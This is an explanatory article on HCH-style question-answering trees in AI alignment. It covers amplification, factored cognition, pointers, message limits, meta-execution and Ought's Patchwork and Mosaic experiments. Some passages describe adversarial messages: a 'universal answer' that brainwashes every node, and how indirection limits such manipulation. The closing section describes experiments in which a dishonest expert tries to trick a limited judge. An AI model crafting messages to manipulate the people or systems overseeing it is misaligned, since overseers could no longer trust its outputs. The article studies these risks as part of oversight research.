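# Pointers and message limits between nodes in HCH-style systems

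## What is HCH, and what do its nodes send each other?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised question-answering system in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Some tasks are too large for any one person to perform or even judge, and HCH precisely describes what a person would conclude about such a task if they could delegate the thinking without limit. How well and how safely such a system works depends a good deal on what the copies may send each other. Researchers have proposed adding two features that plain HCH lacks: pointers, which are short references to data that a copy can pass on unread, and limits on how much any copy reads.

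*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first published January 2016) explains the basic version with a man named Hugh and a question-answering machine. Hugh can ask the machine anything, and it answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. One is that nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh. He therefore defined variants that could be built, such as HCHᴾ, in which an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

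### How the recursion ends

Commenting on Christiano's post, Richard_Kennaway asked how the machine ever produces an answer. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the copy's copy. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine is never used.

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let f(Q) be the machine's answer to Q, and let H(Q, f) be what Hugh says when he faces Q with the machine at hand. The definition requires that

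f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every question Q.

Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats what comes back. Then H(Q, f) is f(Q), and the requirement becomes f(Q) = f(Q), which any collection of answers satisfies, including nonsense. When another commenter, cousin_it, raised this point, Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if chains of questions can run forever, and that some of them may be bad.

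The commenter Vaniver described how the recursion can end. Hugh answers what he can himself and splits a question only when it is too complicated for him. As long as each subquestion is smaller than its parent question, in some ordering that has a bottom, every chain ends at a Hugh who needs no help. The Hugh above him uses that answer to settle his own question, and so on up to the top. Copies of Hugh can help by passing down a count of how many times the question has been split, or the whole trail of questions so far, which lets a Hugh notice that A depends on B, B on C and C on A. A copy can also report back that it made no progress.

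Kennaway replied that the machine only gives the answer that unaided Hugh would have reached, but sooner. That is right if Hugh has unlimited time, but not if each copy has a fixed amount of time. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, treats HCH in this second way, as a family of systems with two parameters, the person h and the time t that each copy gets to think. Cousin_it gave the example of a tree with ten levels, in which each copy has one day and ten questions. That tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies, which together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree, if its copies could also use pointers, might start without any calculus and reach general relativity, though he said this is hard to know. Cousin_it doubted it, since one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

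### One tree, message by message

A tree this large is hard to picture, but Vaniver also gave a small example, a mathematical conjecture, that shows everything the people in the tree send each other. Each person is a node, with their own question and view of the data. In later systems, a node is one call to a model. Any text that passes from one node to another is a message.

The Hugh at the top reads the conjecture and sees that he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C. He asks about each separately. The Hugh who receives A finds that he needs lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac. Suppose B and C are easy enough to prove directly, and nobody makes progress on Ac. The messages are then as follows.

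| Node | Question it receives | Answers it gets back | Answer it sends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The conjecture | Proofs of A, B and C | Proof of the conjecture |
| A | Lemma A | Proofs of Aa and Ab; "no progress" on Ac | Proof of A that manages without Ac |
| B | Lemma B | None | Proof of B |
| C | Lemma C | None | Proof of C |
| Aa | Lemma Aa | None | Proof of Aa |
| Ab | Lemma Ab | None | Proof of Ab |
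| Ac | Lemma Ac | None | "No progress" |

Seven questions go down the tree and seven answers come back up. One question and one answer pass between the top node and whoever posed the problem, and the other twelve messages pass between nodes. The Hugh who works on Aa learns of the conjecture only if his question mentions it. The Hugh at the top sees only what the Hugh at A chose to write about A, not Aa, Ab or Ac themselves. No messages pass between branches either. If the Hugh at B also needed Aa, he would have to ask for a fresh proof, and Vaniver noted that a large tree might prove one lemma thousands of times.

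### Amplification, distillation and factored cognition

The practical proposal is to train a model to answer as the tree would, rather than to hire people to fill the tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to do this in two repeated steps. In the amplification step, a person H answers a question by asking copies of a model X subquestions and combining their answers. The paper calls this joint system Amplifyᴴ(X). In the second step, usually called distillation, X learns to predict the joint system's answers, so that one fast model can do the work of a slow group. H then repeats the process with the improved X.

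At first X answers at random, so H has to answer without its help. X learns H's simple answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that X imitates. If training settled perfectly, X would answer every question just as H does with X's help, which is the condition f(Q) = H(Q, f) again. HCH is therefore the ideal the method aims for. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the method imitative amplification when the model learns by imitating the joint system.

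However, the finished model does not have to contain a tree. Christiano and colleagues expect training to discard the hierarchy, and X may solve a problem in a quite different way. Messages that someone could read or shorten exist only in the amplification step, between H and the copies of X.

All of this assumes that the work can be divided. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can break essentially any task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones, until one person can do each piece in a short time. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that set out to test the idea, presents it as a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. Ought asks what such a group could do and which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach. The pieces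 have to be "small and mostly context-free", because the people who work on them don't know the big picture.

For their training method, Christiano and colleagues need only the weaker condition that a person who coordinates several copies of X does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. Their example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. One copy compares how useful the designs are, another compares costs, and others look for risks. The copy that handles costs can split its question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person at the top then weighs the replies, which requires value judgments as well as facts.

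Their experiments were much simpler than this, using five algorithmic tasks and a hand-coded procedure in place of the human. In one task, the model had to apply a permutation σ of up to 64 items k times to an item x. The procedure halves the problem by asking for σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) in place of σ²ᵏ(x), and it stops at "what is σ(x)?", which it can look up. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop works when someone already has a good way to split the problem. The hypothesis is about whether people can find such splits for messy real tasks, and the paper says its experiments provide no evidence on that.

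### Model calls in place of people

A tree of this kind no longer needs people in it. A language model is a program that takes a text, its prompt, and writes a continuation, so one call to a model can take one question and return one answer. Ought's later tutorial of the same name applied factored cognition to language models. It calls programs that describe how to break down a task "recipes", and the hope is that explicit steps make the reasoning easier for people to supervise.

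A subcall is a model call that another model call starts in order to do part of its task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model writes and runs code in a programming session that includes a function called `llm_query`, which takes a prompt and returns text. According to the model's instructions, the called model can handle around 500,000 characters. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes the same function as a single completion by a sub-model, which takes one string of text and returns another. In its experiments, the calling and called models are the same, just as every node in Christiano's tree is Hugh.

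Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, strip the mechanism down to two operations, call and return:

1. The parent writes a subquestion q between two special markers.
2. The system suspends the parent's text and starts a fresh one that contains only q.
3. The child works on q, and may make calls of its own.
4. The child writes its answer a between two other markers.
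5. The system throws away the rest of the child's text and adds only a to the parent's.

In the basic version, the parent sees only the reply and no longer has the wording of q. Yang and colleagues also define a variant in which every child can read the original problem as well as its own question. Calls and returns work as before, but a node is much less isolated than the Hugh who worked on Aa. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) builds on the basic scheme, in which the model reads only the part of the record that belongs to the current subproblem.

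So a subcall is like a node only in that it reads one question, may ask others, and sends up one answer. Arguments about what a node can read apply to subcalls too, but arguments that rely on Hugh's good judgment don't, because nobody trained these models to predict what a particular prudent person would say.

### Tokens and bits

We can measure how much a node reads in tokens or in bits. Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two possibilities, so b bits can pick out one possibility among 2ᵇ. If a vocabulary has V tokens, one token carries at most log₂ V bits. A message of exactly L tokens can take Vᴸ forms, so it carries at most L × log₂ V bits. Ordinary prose carries less than this because most strings of tokens are gibberish.

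In one task from the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model receives a network of 64 points with 128 one-way links and has to find the distance from one point to another. They write each point as a pair of tokens from a set of eight symbols. Each token therefore carries 3 bits, and a pair carries 6, enough to tell 64 points apart. A link joins two points, so it takes 12 bits and can have 4,096 forms. All 128 links take 1,536 bits. For comparison, each token from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits.

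### What a question has to hold

The question "what is the distance from s to t?" needs about 12 bits to name its two points, but a Hugh who received only those bits could not answer, because he would know nothing about the network. In plain HCH a node knows only its question and the answers it gets, so the question would also have to include the other 1,536 bits. Likewise, a node asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document can read the document only if the question includes it. Splitting the work doesn't remove the difficulty, since somebody has to read the document to copy the right parts into the right subquestions. When the answer is one sentence in a very long text, finding that sentence is the hard part. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that recursion can't make a subcall's text shorter than the input it must read. In their work on amplification, Christiano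 and colleagues go a step beyond plain HCH by letting H look at small parts of the input as needed.

Longer questions and answers would solve this, but a message long enough to hold a proof can also hold a persuasive argument that convinces the node reading it of something false. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it described an extreme case, a "universal answer" u that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning u himself. If every Hugh consults the machine before he replies, and the machine returns u for every question, then every Hugh returns u as well. This satisfies the condition f(Q) = H(Q, f), so the definition of HCH does not exclude it. Christiano replied that someone would have to do the work of ruling out a bad solution, and that he would not count on a method to find the right one by itself. The difficulty of that work depends partly on message size. A person could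 check all 4,096 possible 12-bit messages for harm in advance, but could not check every possible prompt of 500,000 characters.

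## How does a pointer let a node use data it has not read?

A pointer lets a node refer to a piece of data without reading it and leave the reading to someone else. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to build a strong problem-solver out of many short pieces of human work, introduces pointers with a task that plain HCH can't start, which is sorting a list of a million elements. Each person in the tree has 15 minutes, so the first person can't finish reading the question, let alone divide it among others. If the question is "Sort the list #1", where #1 is a pointer to the list, the first person can read it in a second.

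The first person can then get the list sorted without seeing any of it. Merge sort, a standard method in programming, works well here:

1. Ask for the two halves of #1. The answer consists of two new pointers, #2 and #3.
2. Ask one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3. They send back #4 and #5.
3. Ask a copy to merge #4 and #5 into one sorted list, which comes back as #6.
4. Reply with #6.

The copies who receive the halves follow the same steps, and after about 20 rounds of halving no list has more than one element. Someone has to read the elements to compare them, but each comparison involves only two elements, and a separate copy can make each one. The whole sort takes about 20 million comparisons.

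### Nested messages

Ought creates pointers by putting messages inside other messages. Its example is the product 351 × 5019, which a person can split into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and one more 5019. Without pointers, the first subquestion is "What is 300 * 5019?", and the copy who gets it reads both numbers. With nested messages, the person who asks can put square brackets around any part of the question:

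`What is [300] * [5019]?`

Each part in brackets becomes a message of its own, and the next copy sees a pointer in its place:

`What is #1 * #2?`

This copy knows that it has to multiply two things, but not what they are. It can pass the pointers on, ask about them or expand them.

| Action | Example | What the node learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | Put `#1` and `#2` into a new question or into the answer | Nothing about either number |
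| Ask about it | Ask another node "Is #1 equal to 1?" | Yes or no |
| Expand it | View `#2` | 5019 |

Suppose #1 had been 1. The node would get the answer "yes" and could send back #2 as the product without learning which number #2 stood for. Another node in the tree would still have to expand #1 to answer the question, and the first node would have to trust its reply.

Expanding a pointer opens only one layer. A list might be the message "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2", and a node that expands it sees those words and two more pointers. A very large object can therefore be a tree of short messages. A node must decide which pointer to open using only the words around the pointers.

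Pointers also pass up the tree in answers. In another of Ought's examples, a node must work out how many US dimes would fill a bathtub and has a pointer, #1, to that task. It asks for a few ways to approach #1 and receives #2, a list of five approaches. It then asks another node to apply each approach in #2 to #1, and receives #3, a list of five results. The node has now organised five attempts at the problem without reading any of them. It could then ask which result in #3 looks most reliable and expand only that one.

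Nested messages come from annotated functional programming, an earlier idea that Christiano built into his later proposals. In functional programming, programs compute new values and never alter old ones. Ought notes that other ways of building such unalterable data would work as well as square brackets, and that pointers can take other visual forms. For example, when a screen shows one page of a book, arrows to the next and previous pages act as pointers.

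### A book as a chain of sentences

Ought also shows how a node could start to summarise a book that is far too long to fit in its question. The book is stored as a linked list, a chain of messages that each contain one sentence and a pointer to the rest. The node receives "Summarize the book #1". It expands #1 and sees the novel's opening line, "Who is John Galt?", and #2. It then expands #2 to get the second sentence and #3, and expands #3 to get the third sentence and #4. By then it has read three words of instructions and 25 words of the novel, and can reach the rest through #4.

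If the node keeps following pointers itself, it will end up reading the whole book. Pointers limit how much a node reads only if it passes the rest of the chain to another node.

Suppose a book has 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, and no summary may be longer than 50 words. The first node expands the pointer #1, reads one sentence and asks a second node to "Summarize the book #2". The second node reads one sentence and passes on the rest in the same way. The last node finds no further pointer, so it summarises its own sentence. The summaries then go back up the chain, and each node combines its own sentence with the summary it receives. A node in the middle reads at most 73 words, with 3 from the question, 20 from the book and up to 50 from the summary.

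A linked list opens in only one direction, so this chain has to be 1,000 nodes long. The book could instead be a tree, with pointers to ten parts at the top, ten pages in each part and ten sentences on each page. Each page's node would read ten sentences, each part's node ten page summaries, and the top node ten part summaries. The three ways of reading the book compare as follows, not counting the pointers themselves.

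| Method | Nodes | Most words one node reads | Words all nodes read | Longest chain of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node expands everything | 1 | 20,003 | 20,003 | 1 |
| One sentence per node | 1,000 | 73 | 72,950 | 1,000 |
| Tree of parts and pages | 111 | 503 | 25,833 | 3 |

Each reader in the chain of 1,000 nodes reads the least, but together they read more than three times as much as a single reader would, mostly in summaries of summaries. They may also summarise the story badly, because the last node has to summarise one sentence without knowing who the characters are or what has happened to them. Each node could add a pointer to a summary of the story so far, which the next node could expand if it got confused. This would add a little more reading.

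### Decisions that fit any data

A node's actions can't depend on the contents of a pointer it hasn't expanded. The system can therefore save the node's decision and reuse it for different data, which programmers call caching. Ought illustrates this with the question "What is the length of list #1?"

The node first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the node replies 0. Otherwise it asks for the list without its first element and gets #2. It then asks for the length of #2 and gets #3, asks for 1 + #3 and gets #4, and replies with #4. The copy asked for the length of #2 sees that list as #1, because every node numbers its own pointers. Its question looks exactly like the one its parent received, so the saved decisions apply to it too.

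A person only has to make six decisions: what to ask first, what to reply if the list is empty, and four more for a non-empty list. The system can then find the length of a list with three elements or three million without consulting the person again about these steps. Other nodes still have to determine whether a list is empty and add 1 to a number.

Given enough nodes, a system with pointers and subquestions can combine simple steps like these to compute whatever a computer can. A Turing machine is a basic model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Ought points out that each node could carry out one step of such a machine while seeing only the current symbol, with the rest of the tape behind pointers. This result is about what is possible in principle, and it doesn't help anyone work out which steps would answer a hard question about, say, economic policy.

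### Pointers to other nodes

In the basic version of HCH, a node gives one answer and disappears. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which a node can return to a copy it has already consulted and continue the conversation. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) calls the basic version weak HCH, and notes that most people use "HCH" for the weak version while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

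To make follow-up questions possible, Ought separates creating a node from sending it a message, and uses @ for pointers to nodes:

| What the asker does | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Creates a node | `@1`, a node that has read nothing yet |
| Asks `@1` for the size of a football field | The size of an American football field, and `@2` |
| Asks `@2` "What about a soccer field?" | The size of a soccer field, and `@3` |

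@1, @2 and @3 are the same node at different moments. The second question makes sense to @2, which has the first exchange in its memory, but would not make sense to @1. The asker keeps all three pointers and can return to any of them any number of times. For example, it could ask @2 about a tennis court instead, and that conversation would not mention soccer.

A node can also send these pointers to others. In an example from Ought, a node asks @1 to let @2 and @3 debate question #1 and return a list of their arguments. The asker reads the list but not the debate, and may not have read the question either.

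Pointers to nodes are harder to keep track of than pointers to data. The data pointer #1 refers to one fixed message, so we can tell how much a node will learn by expanding it. A node that holds the node pointer @1 can ask @1 a thousand questions and get a different answer to each. What it can learn depends on how many questions it may ask, how long the answers are, and which pointers @1 has.

A pointer can also help a node find out what its question is for. Ought proposes a "reflect" command that gives a node a pointer, such as #1, to a record of the whole computation, which could include the nodes above it. If a node has to find an area but doesn't know which unit its parent wants, it can ask another node which unit would be most useful, given the record at #1, and get back "m2". The first node reads only that reply, but it could have used the same pointer to look into any question above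 its own.

### Why nothing ever changes

The football example works only because answering does not change @1. Christiano applies this rule throughout meta-execution, his scheme in which nodes process an input through pointers so that none of them has to read all of it. Messages and nodes are immutable, meaning they cannot change once created. If node A receives question q and gives answer a, the asker gets a pointer to a new node, A′, which contains a record of q and a. The original A has no record of either. Likewise, sorting a list produces a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one.

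Nodes can't change the data a pointer refers to, mainly because this rule makes it easier to say what each node should do. Suppose two nodes have a pointer to the same list of job applicants, and one wants to know who applied tenth. If the other could sort the list alphabetically in place, the first would get the wrong name, though neither had made an obvious mistake. To avoid this, every node would have to know who else uses the list and what they expect of it. Programmers have many conventions for such cases, and the people in the tree would need to know the right one from the beginning.

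When nothing changes, a node influences the rest of the computation only through its reply, so its instructions can be as short as Ought's: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

A computer can save and copy a program's state, but nobody can do this with a person's state of mind. Ought therefore treats the workspace, the written record of a node's question and its work so far, as the node's memory. When a follow-up question arrives, a different worker reads the workspace and takes over. The new worker lacks anything the earlier one knew but didn't write down, so good notes are important. Language models suit this approach better than people do, because a model call starts from text that the system can save.

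The outside world also changes. Looking something up on Wikipedia causes few problems, since most pages change slowly. But in a conversation with a user, every message affects what comes next, so several nodes talking to the same user would interfere with one another. Ought suggests using a special pointer for such conversations, such as &1, that nodes cannot copy. A node that passes &1 to another node loses it. Sending a message through &1 uses it up, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2.

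Zhu describes strong HCH differently, as a system whose nodes can talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. Zhu thinks this memory could help with tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as designing a rocket when nobody in the tree knows calculus. Each person would do a small part of a job that no one understands, like an ant in a colony, though Zhu was unsure how the details would work. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views but said he would have put many small points differently.

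If any node can overwrite the shared memory, the memory breaks the rule that nothing changes. A note from one branch of the tree could also reach another branch without passing through any node above them. The two accounts are consistent only if a node that adds to the memory gets a pointer to a new version and has to pass that pointer on. Zhu also says that strong HCH can run any Turing machine and so escapes the limits of weak HCH. Ought gets the same result from pointers to data, so the result doesn't require direct contact between nodes.

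### Meta-execution and its level of indirection

In the examples so far, each node reads the wording of its question, and pointers hide only some of the data. Meta-execution hides the question as well. Christiano calls this a "level of indirection", and it puzzled some of his readers. Donovan, in *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, guessed that without the indirection, the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered, instead of a general question about what an agent should do next.

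Ought's explanation supports this guess. Take any system M that calls on a person H whenever it needs a decision, and write it as M(H). Each time, H sees a context, such as a question and the answers so far, and chooses an action. Meta-execution replaces H with another copy of the whole system, which gives M(M(H)). Every decision that H would have made alone now goes to a tree of people, who reach it as follows:

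1. The system puts the context behind a pointer and asks the first person in the tree, "What action should we take in context #1?"
2. That person can expand a pointer, create a node, send a message to a node and read the reply, or finish with an answer. The nodes below have the same options.
3. The system works out from the final answer which action to take.
4. It carries out the action, updates the context and starts again.

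The context can be split into very small pieces. In Ought's illustration, #1 expands into a description of a question, with a pointer to its first word and another to the remaining words. The first word expands into a pointer to its first letter and another to the rest, and a node finds the letter "R" only after that. If the word is "Read", a node needs about ten expansions to spell it out. Most nodes won't do this, because they can ask another node what kind of question it is.

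The third step also works in small pieces, since the final answer may itself be full of pointers. To turn it into ordinary text, the system can ask for the first character, then for the rest. It can identify the character by asking about its number in ASCII, a standard code for characters. It asks whether the number is even or odd, then asks the same about half of it, rounded down, and so on. For the letter R, the numbers are 82, 41, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1, so seven answers are enough to identify it. If a reply isn't one of the expected words, the system asks again.

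All this takes many steps. If a task requires 1,000 decisions and each decision takes a tree of people 10,000 steps, the task takes 10 million steps. Caching can reduce the total, because many steps don't depend on what is behind the pointers. Christiano's scheme can also include a budget of, for example, a billion operations. Expanding a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a node has to share its budget with any node it asks for help. When a node runs out, it must reply at once, even if only to explain that it needs more. The budget limits how many times a node can look at something, but not how much text it sees each time.

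Donovan suggested that HCH with nested messages mainly makes the group more capable, while the extra layer of indirection mainly makes it harder to attack. Ought's account fits this fairly well. Pointers and subquestions are already enough for any computation, so indirection can't add to what is possible in principle. But if reading a certain context would make H malfunction, indirection may let the group analyse that context piece by piece, without anyone reading it whole. Nested messages already provide some of this protection, but a node still has to read whatever wording its question contains. In meta-execution, the first person reads a fixed sentence that the designers wrote, though people further down still read questions that other nodes wrote.

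However, indirection can also make the group more capable in practice. A person might read a whole chapter of a mathematics textbook and still not understand it well enough to use it. A group could apply the chapter's ideas and rules a little at a time, without any member understanding the whole. Indirection also gives Ought a second way to handle conversations. The system can ask what message to send next, given the transcript behind pointer #1, and ask again with a longer transcript each time the user replies. Any node that didn't look at the new part of the transcript would do the same as before, so the system can reuse its work.

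### Does the person at the top still have to divide the work?

Strong HCH has a drawback for amplification, a process that trains each new model to imitate a person H working with the previous model. After enough rounds, the model Aₖ produced by round k will be better than H at most things. In weak HCH, each copy of Aₖ gives one answer and disappears, so H still has a reason to divide a hard question among several copies. In strong HCH, H could give the whole question to one copy and keep telling it to continue. If that works as well as anything H could organise, H no longer needs to manage the work.

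This would be a serious problem, because H's division of the work is the only one certain to happen. Aₖ need not contain a tree of its own, so if H stops dividing questions, they may not be divided at all. The result would then be a model that thinks for a long time and oversees the next model. That could still be safe, but the argument for its safety could not rely on small, separate tasks.

One reply is that H, as a person, can follow an instruction to divide each question rather than rely on a single copy. But H would then lose some of the ability that follow-up questions provide. The designers would have to decide how many follow-ups to allow, trading ability against safety, and strong HCH would no longer be a clear improvement on weak HCH.

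Ought's design suggests a firmer reply, since it limits the visible part of every workspace to a fixed size. As H keeps questioning one copy, the record of their conversation grows until the copy can't see all of it. The copy then has to put earlier notes behind pointers and ask other nodes about them, so it has to divide the work whether or not H does. This reply depends entirely on the size limit, because if a single workspace has room for the whole task, the copy can expand every pointer and do the job alone.

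## How did Ought's Patchwork and Mosaic handle pointers and limits?

In 2018 Ought built two programs, Patchwork and Mosaic, to test these ideas with people. Patchwork handled pointers carefully but set no limit on how much a participant could read. Mosaic also had pointers, and within months it had limits on time and the number of characters.

Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* describes the original plan to combine subquestions, pointers and caching with workspaces that people could keep improving after a first answer. Its author had found question-answering trees "challenging" without such edits, which reduce reliance on any one person. The plan postponed meta-execution because it would need a great deal of human work before it could do anything by itself. The plan also left open how people should hide and reveal text. One idea was to name every paragraph, list item and link automatically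 so that people could refer to them in messages.

Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic as a web app, while Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork as a text-only program to work out better foundations for Mosaic's next version, according to Ought's July progress update (Ought, 2018). By then Ought thought it should perhaps have settled the concepts in a program like Patchwork before building a web app.

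### What a Patchwork participant saw

Ought's *Patchwork* showed its user one screen of text at a time, which Ought called a context. It had up to four parts:

- the question, which the participant could read at once
- a scratchpad for notes, also readable
- the subquestions asked so far, with their answers hidden behind pointers
- a pointer to the previous version of the workspace

Patchwork called a pointer "locked" until someone expanded it. A locked pointer looked like `$12`. The pointers `$q1`, `$a1` and `$w1` led to the first subquestion, its answer, and the workspace that had produced the answer. An expanded pointer appeared in square brackets with its contents, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`. The participant had four commands:

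| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ask` | Sends a subquestion to another node |
| `scratch` | Replaces the notes on the scratchpad |
| `unlock` | Expands a pointer |
| `reply` | Answers the question |

Answers also arrived locked, so participants could pass one on without reading it. They could open `$w1` to see how another node had reached its answer. But the saved workspaces didn't record which pointers participants had unlocked, so nobody could use them to fully reconstruct what a node had read.

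### A short session

Suppose someone wants to know whether the letters b and a are listed in alphabetical order. They type `is the list [[b] [[a] []]] sorted?`, where the brackets put each letter, and the rest of the list, behind a pointer. A participant might then take these steps (with simplified pointer numbers):

| Participant types | Screen then shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | `is the list $1 sorted?` |
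| `unlock $1` | `is the list [$1: $2 $3] sorted?` |
| `ask what is the first item of $3?` | The subquestion, with its answer locked at `$a1` |
| `ask does $2 come before $a1 in the alphabet?` | A second subquestion, with its answer locked at `$a2` |
| `unlock $a2` | `[$a2: no]`, once the answer is ready |
| `reply no` | Nothing more, as the question is closed |

The participant never sees a letter. The node that receives the second subquestion has to open both letters to compare them.

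The second subquestion also mentions `$a1` before anyone has found out what `$a1` is. Patchwork allowed this because it made people wait only when they unlocked an answer that wasn't ready. But if a node failed to answer, another node could end up with the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought suggested preparing one follow-up screen for success and another for failure, and starting with the more likely one.

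The program's scheduler decided when to carry out each command and which context to show next. Patchwork had only rough support for several users, so one person would normally play all the nodes in turn. That person would remember the letters from an earlier screen, so the pointers couldn't really isolate one node from another.

### When can the program reuse a decision?

Patchwork cached each participant's action and repeated it whenever an identical context came up. This assumes that a person will act the same way each time they see the same screen.

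Suppose the next question is whether the list c, d is sorted. The first screen is again `is the list $1 sorted?`, because the letters are behind the pointer. Patchwork can therefore unlock `$1`, ask both subquestions and unlock `$a2` without consulting the participant. The screen then differs for the first time, showing "yes" instead of "no", so the participant has to type a reply. After that, Patchwork needs no more input at this level of the tree.

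Caching works best for nodes that read little, so it helps less with the nodes that compare letters. Once both letters are visible, there are 26 × 26 = 676 possible pairs, and a person has to judge each pair the first time it comes up.

But a decision made without looking at the data has to be right for any data that might be there. The session above breaks this rule, because the participant knew the list had two letters and never checked for a third. Given the list a, c, b, Patchwork would repeat the recorded steps, find that a comes before c, and reply "yes". The participant should also have asked whether the rest of the list, `$3`, was sorted.

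Patchwork had no budgets. If someone answered a question by asking the same question again, the program could repeat that step forever, so Weinstein-Raun added a special check for loops. A budget that shrank with every subquestion would have made this check unnecessary, but it would also have weakened the caching. A context with 9,990 steps left looks different from one with 10,000, even if everything else is the same. Ought considered three remedies:

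- Round the budget to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some earlier programs. All budgets from one to a million then give only seven different displays.
- Put the budget behind a pointer, so that a participant sees it only on request.
- Replace exact matching with a method that recognises when two contexts are similar enough.

### Affable and the meaning of pointers

Derek Elkins, whom Ought hired in November 2018, wrote Patchwork's successor, Affable. Ought described it as essentially an interpreter for a simple programming language, in which people supply the code as the program needs it. Affable could export these people's recorded actions as fairly readable Haskell code.

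Elkins tested it with the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function but which can still express any computation. He asked Affable to evaluate two short expressions. One gave a function that returns its input another such function as input. The other gave two inputs to a function that returns the first. The actions recorded for these two let Affable evaluate every later expression by itself, including some that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the exported code. As with the length of a list, a few human decisions covered an unlimited number of inputs, but this task too was mechanical.

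Elkins also wrote documents on exactly what pointers mean in such a system. Ought kept these internal. It said that tidying up its conceptual notes was not a high priority, but offered to share them with anyone interested.

### How Mosaic limited its participants

The first version of Mosaic let people create and edit trees of questions with pointers, but it couldn't distribute work among users. Ought (2018) reported in December that the developer Zak Miller had since overhauled it. Participants saw one workspace at a time, and Mosaic automatically put any text written in square brackets behind a pointer.

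A new scheduler chose each person's next workspace. It kept two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread effort evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure people resolved subquestions before their parent questions. Ought had expected a human manager to do this, but the job was harder than it had thought. In the long run, Ought wanted the question-answering system to make these decisions itself, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

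Miller added two kinds of limit. A time budget gave each workspace a certain amount of time, which ran down as someone worked there and which they could share with a subquestion. Mosaic's bandwidth limit restricted how many characters could enter and leave a workspace. This limit applied to the workspace as a whole, so several short messages could use it up as easily as a single long message.

Some participants, called oracles, had unlimited budgets and all the background information. They answered subquestions that people could clearly have solved by dividing them further, which left more time for the interesting parts of a tree. But a tree that relied on oracles couldn't show that limited participants would have managed the whole task.

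### Did people manage with so little context?

Ought's experiments tested limits more than they tested pointers.

| Task | Pointers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reading questions in Mosaic (2018) | Yes | Usually 90 seconds per workspace |
| Solve programming puzzles in Relay (2018) | None described | 10 minutes per person |
| Choose between two experts' answers (2019) | None described | 650 characters and 6 questions |
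| Judge one step of an argument (2020) | None described | About 400 to 600 characters |

None of them compared the same task with and without pointers, so they can't show how much pointers helped.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour experiments in Mosaic, each with seven to ten people from organisations such as OpenAI. In six of them, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so participants solved only a few of those they attempted. The time limit also made people frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary. Ought concluded that it would be better to limit characters instead of time, for example to 400 in and out of each workspace.

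In earlier internal tests, Ought asked people not to expand too many pointers. It later dropped this rule to make taking part simpler, and let people do anything Mosaic allowed. This suggests that limiting one's own reading was a burden, but Ought published no figures on how often people expanded pointers or how hard they found them to use. Overall, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it doubted that the experiments had reached the hardest part of the problem.

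In Relay, a simpler app by Ben Goldhaber, people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next. In 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, participants solved four. This is weak evidence against dividing the work, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and some introduced errors that later participants inherited.

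### Judges who couldn't read the text

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers piece by piece and began asking them to evaluate experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Even moderately interesting tasks needed enormous trees, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If experts can already produce good answers, there is also no need to rebuild their ability out of small steps.

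In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question also got two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could mislead the judge but couldn't lie about what the text said or where a quote appeared.

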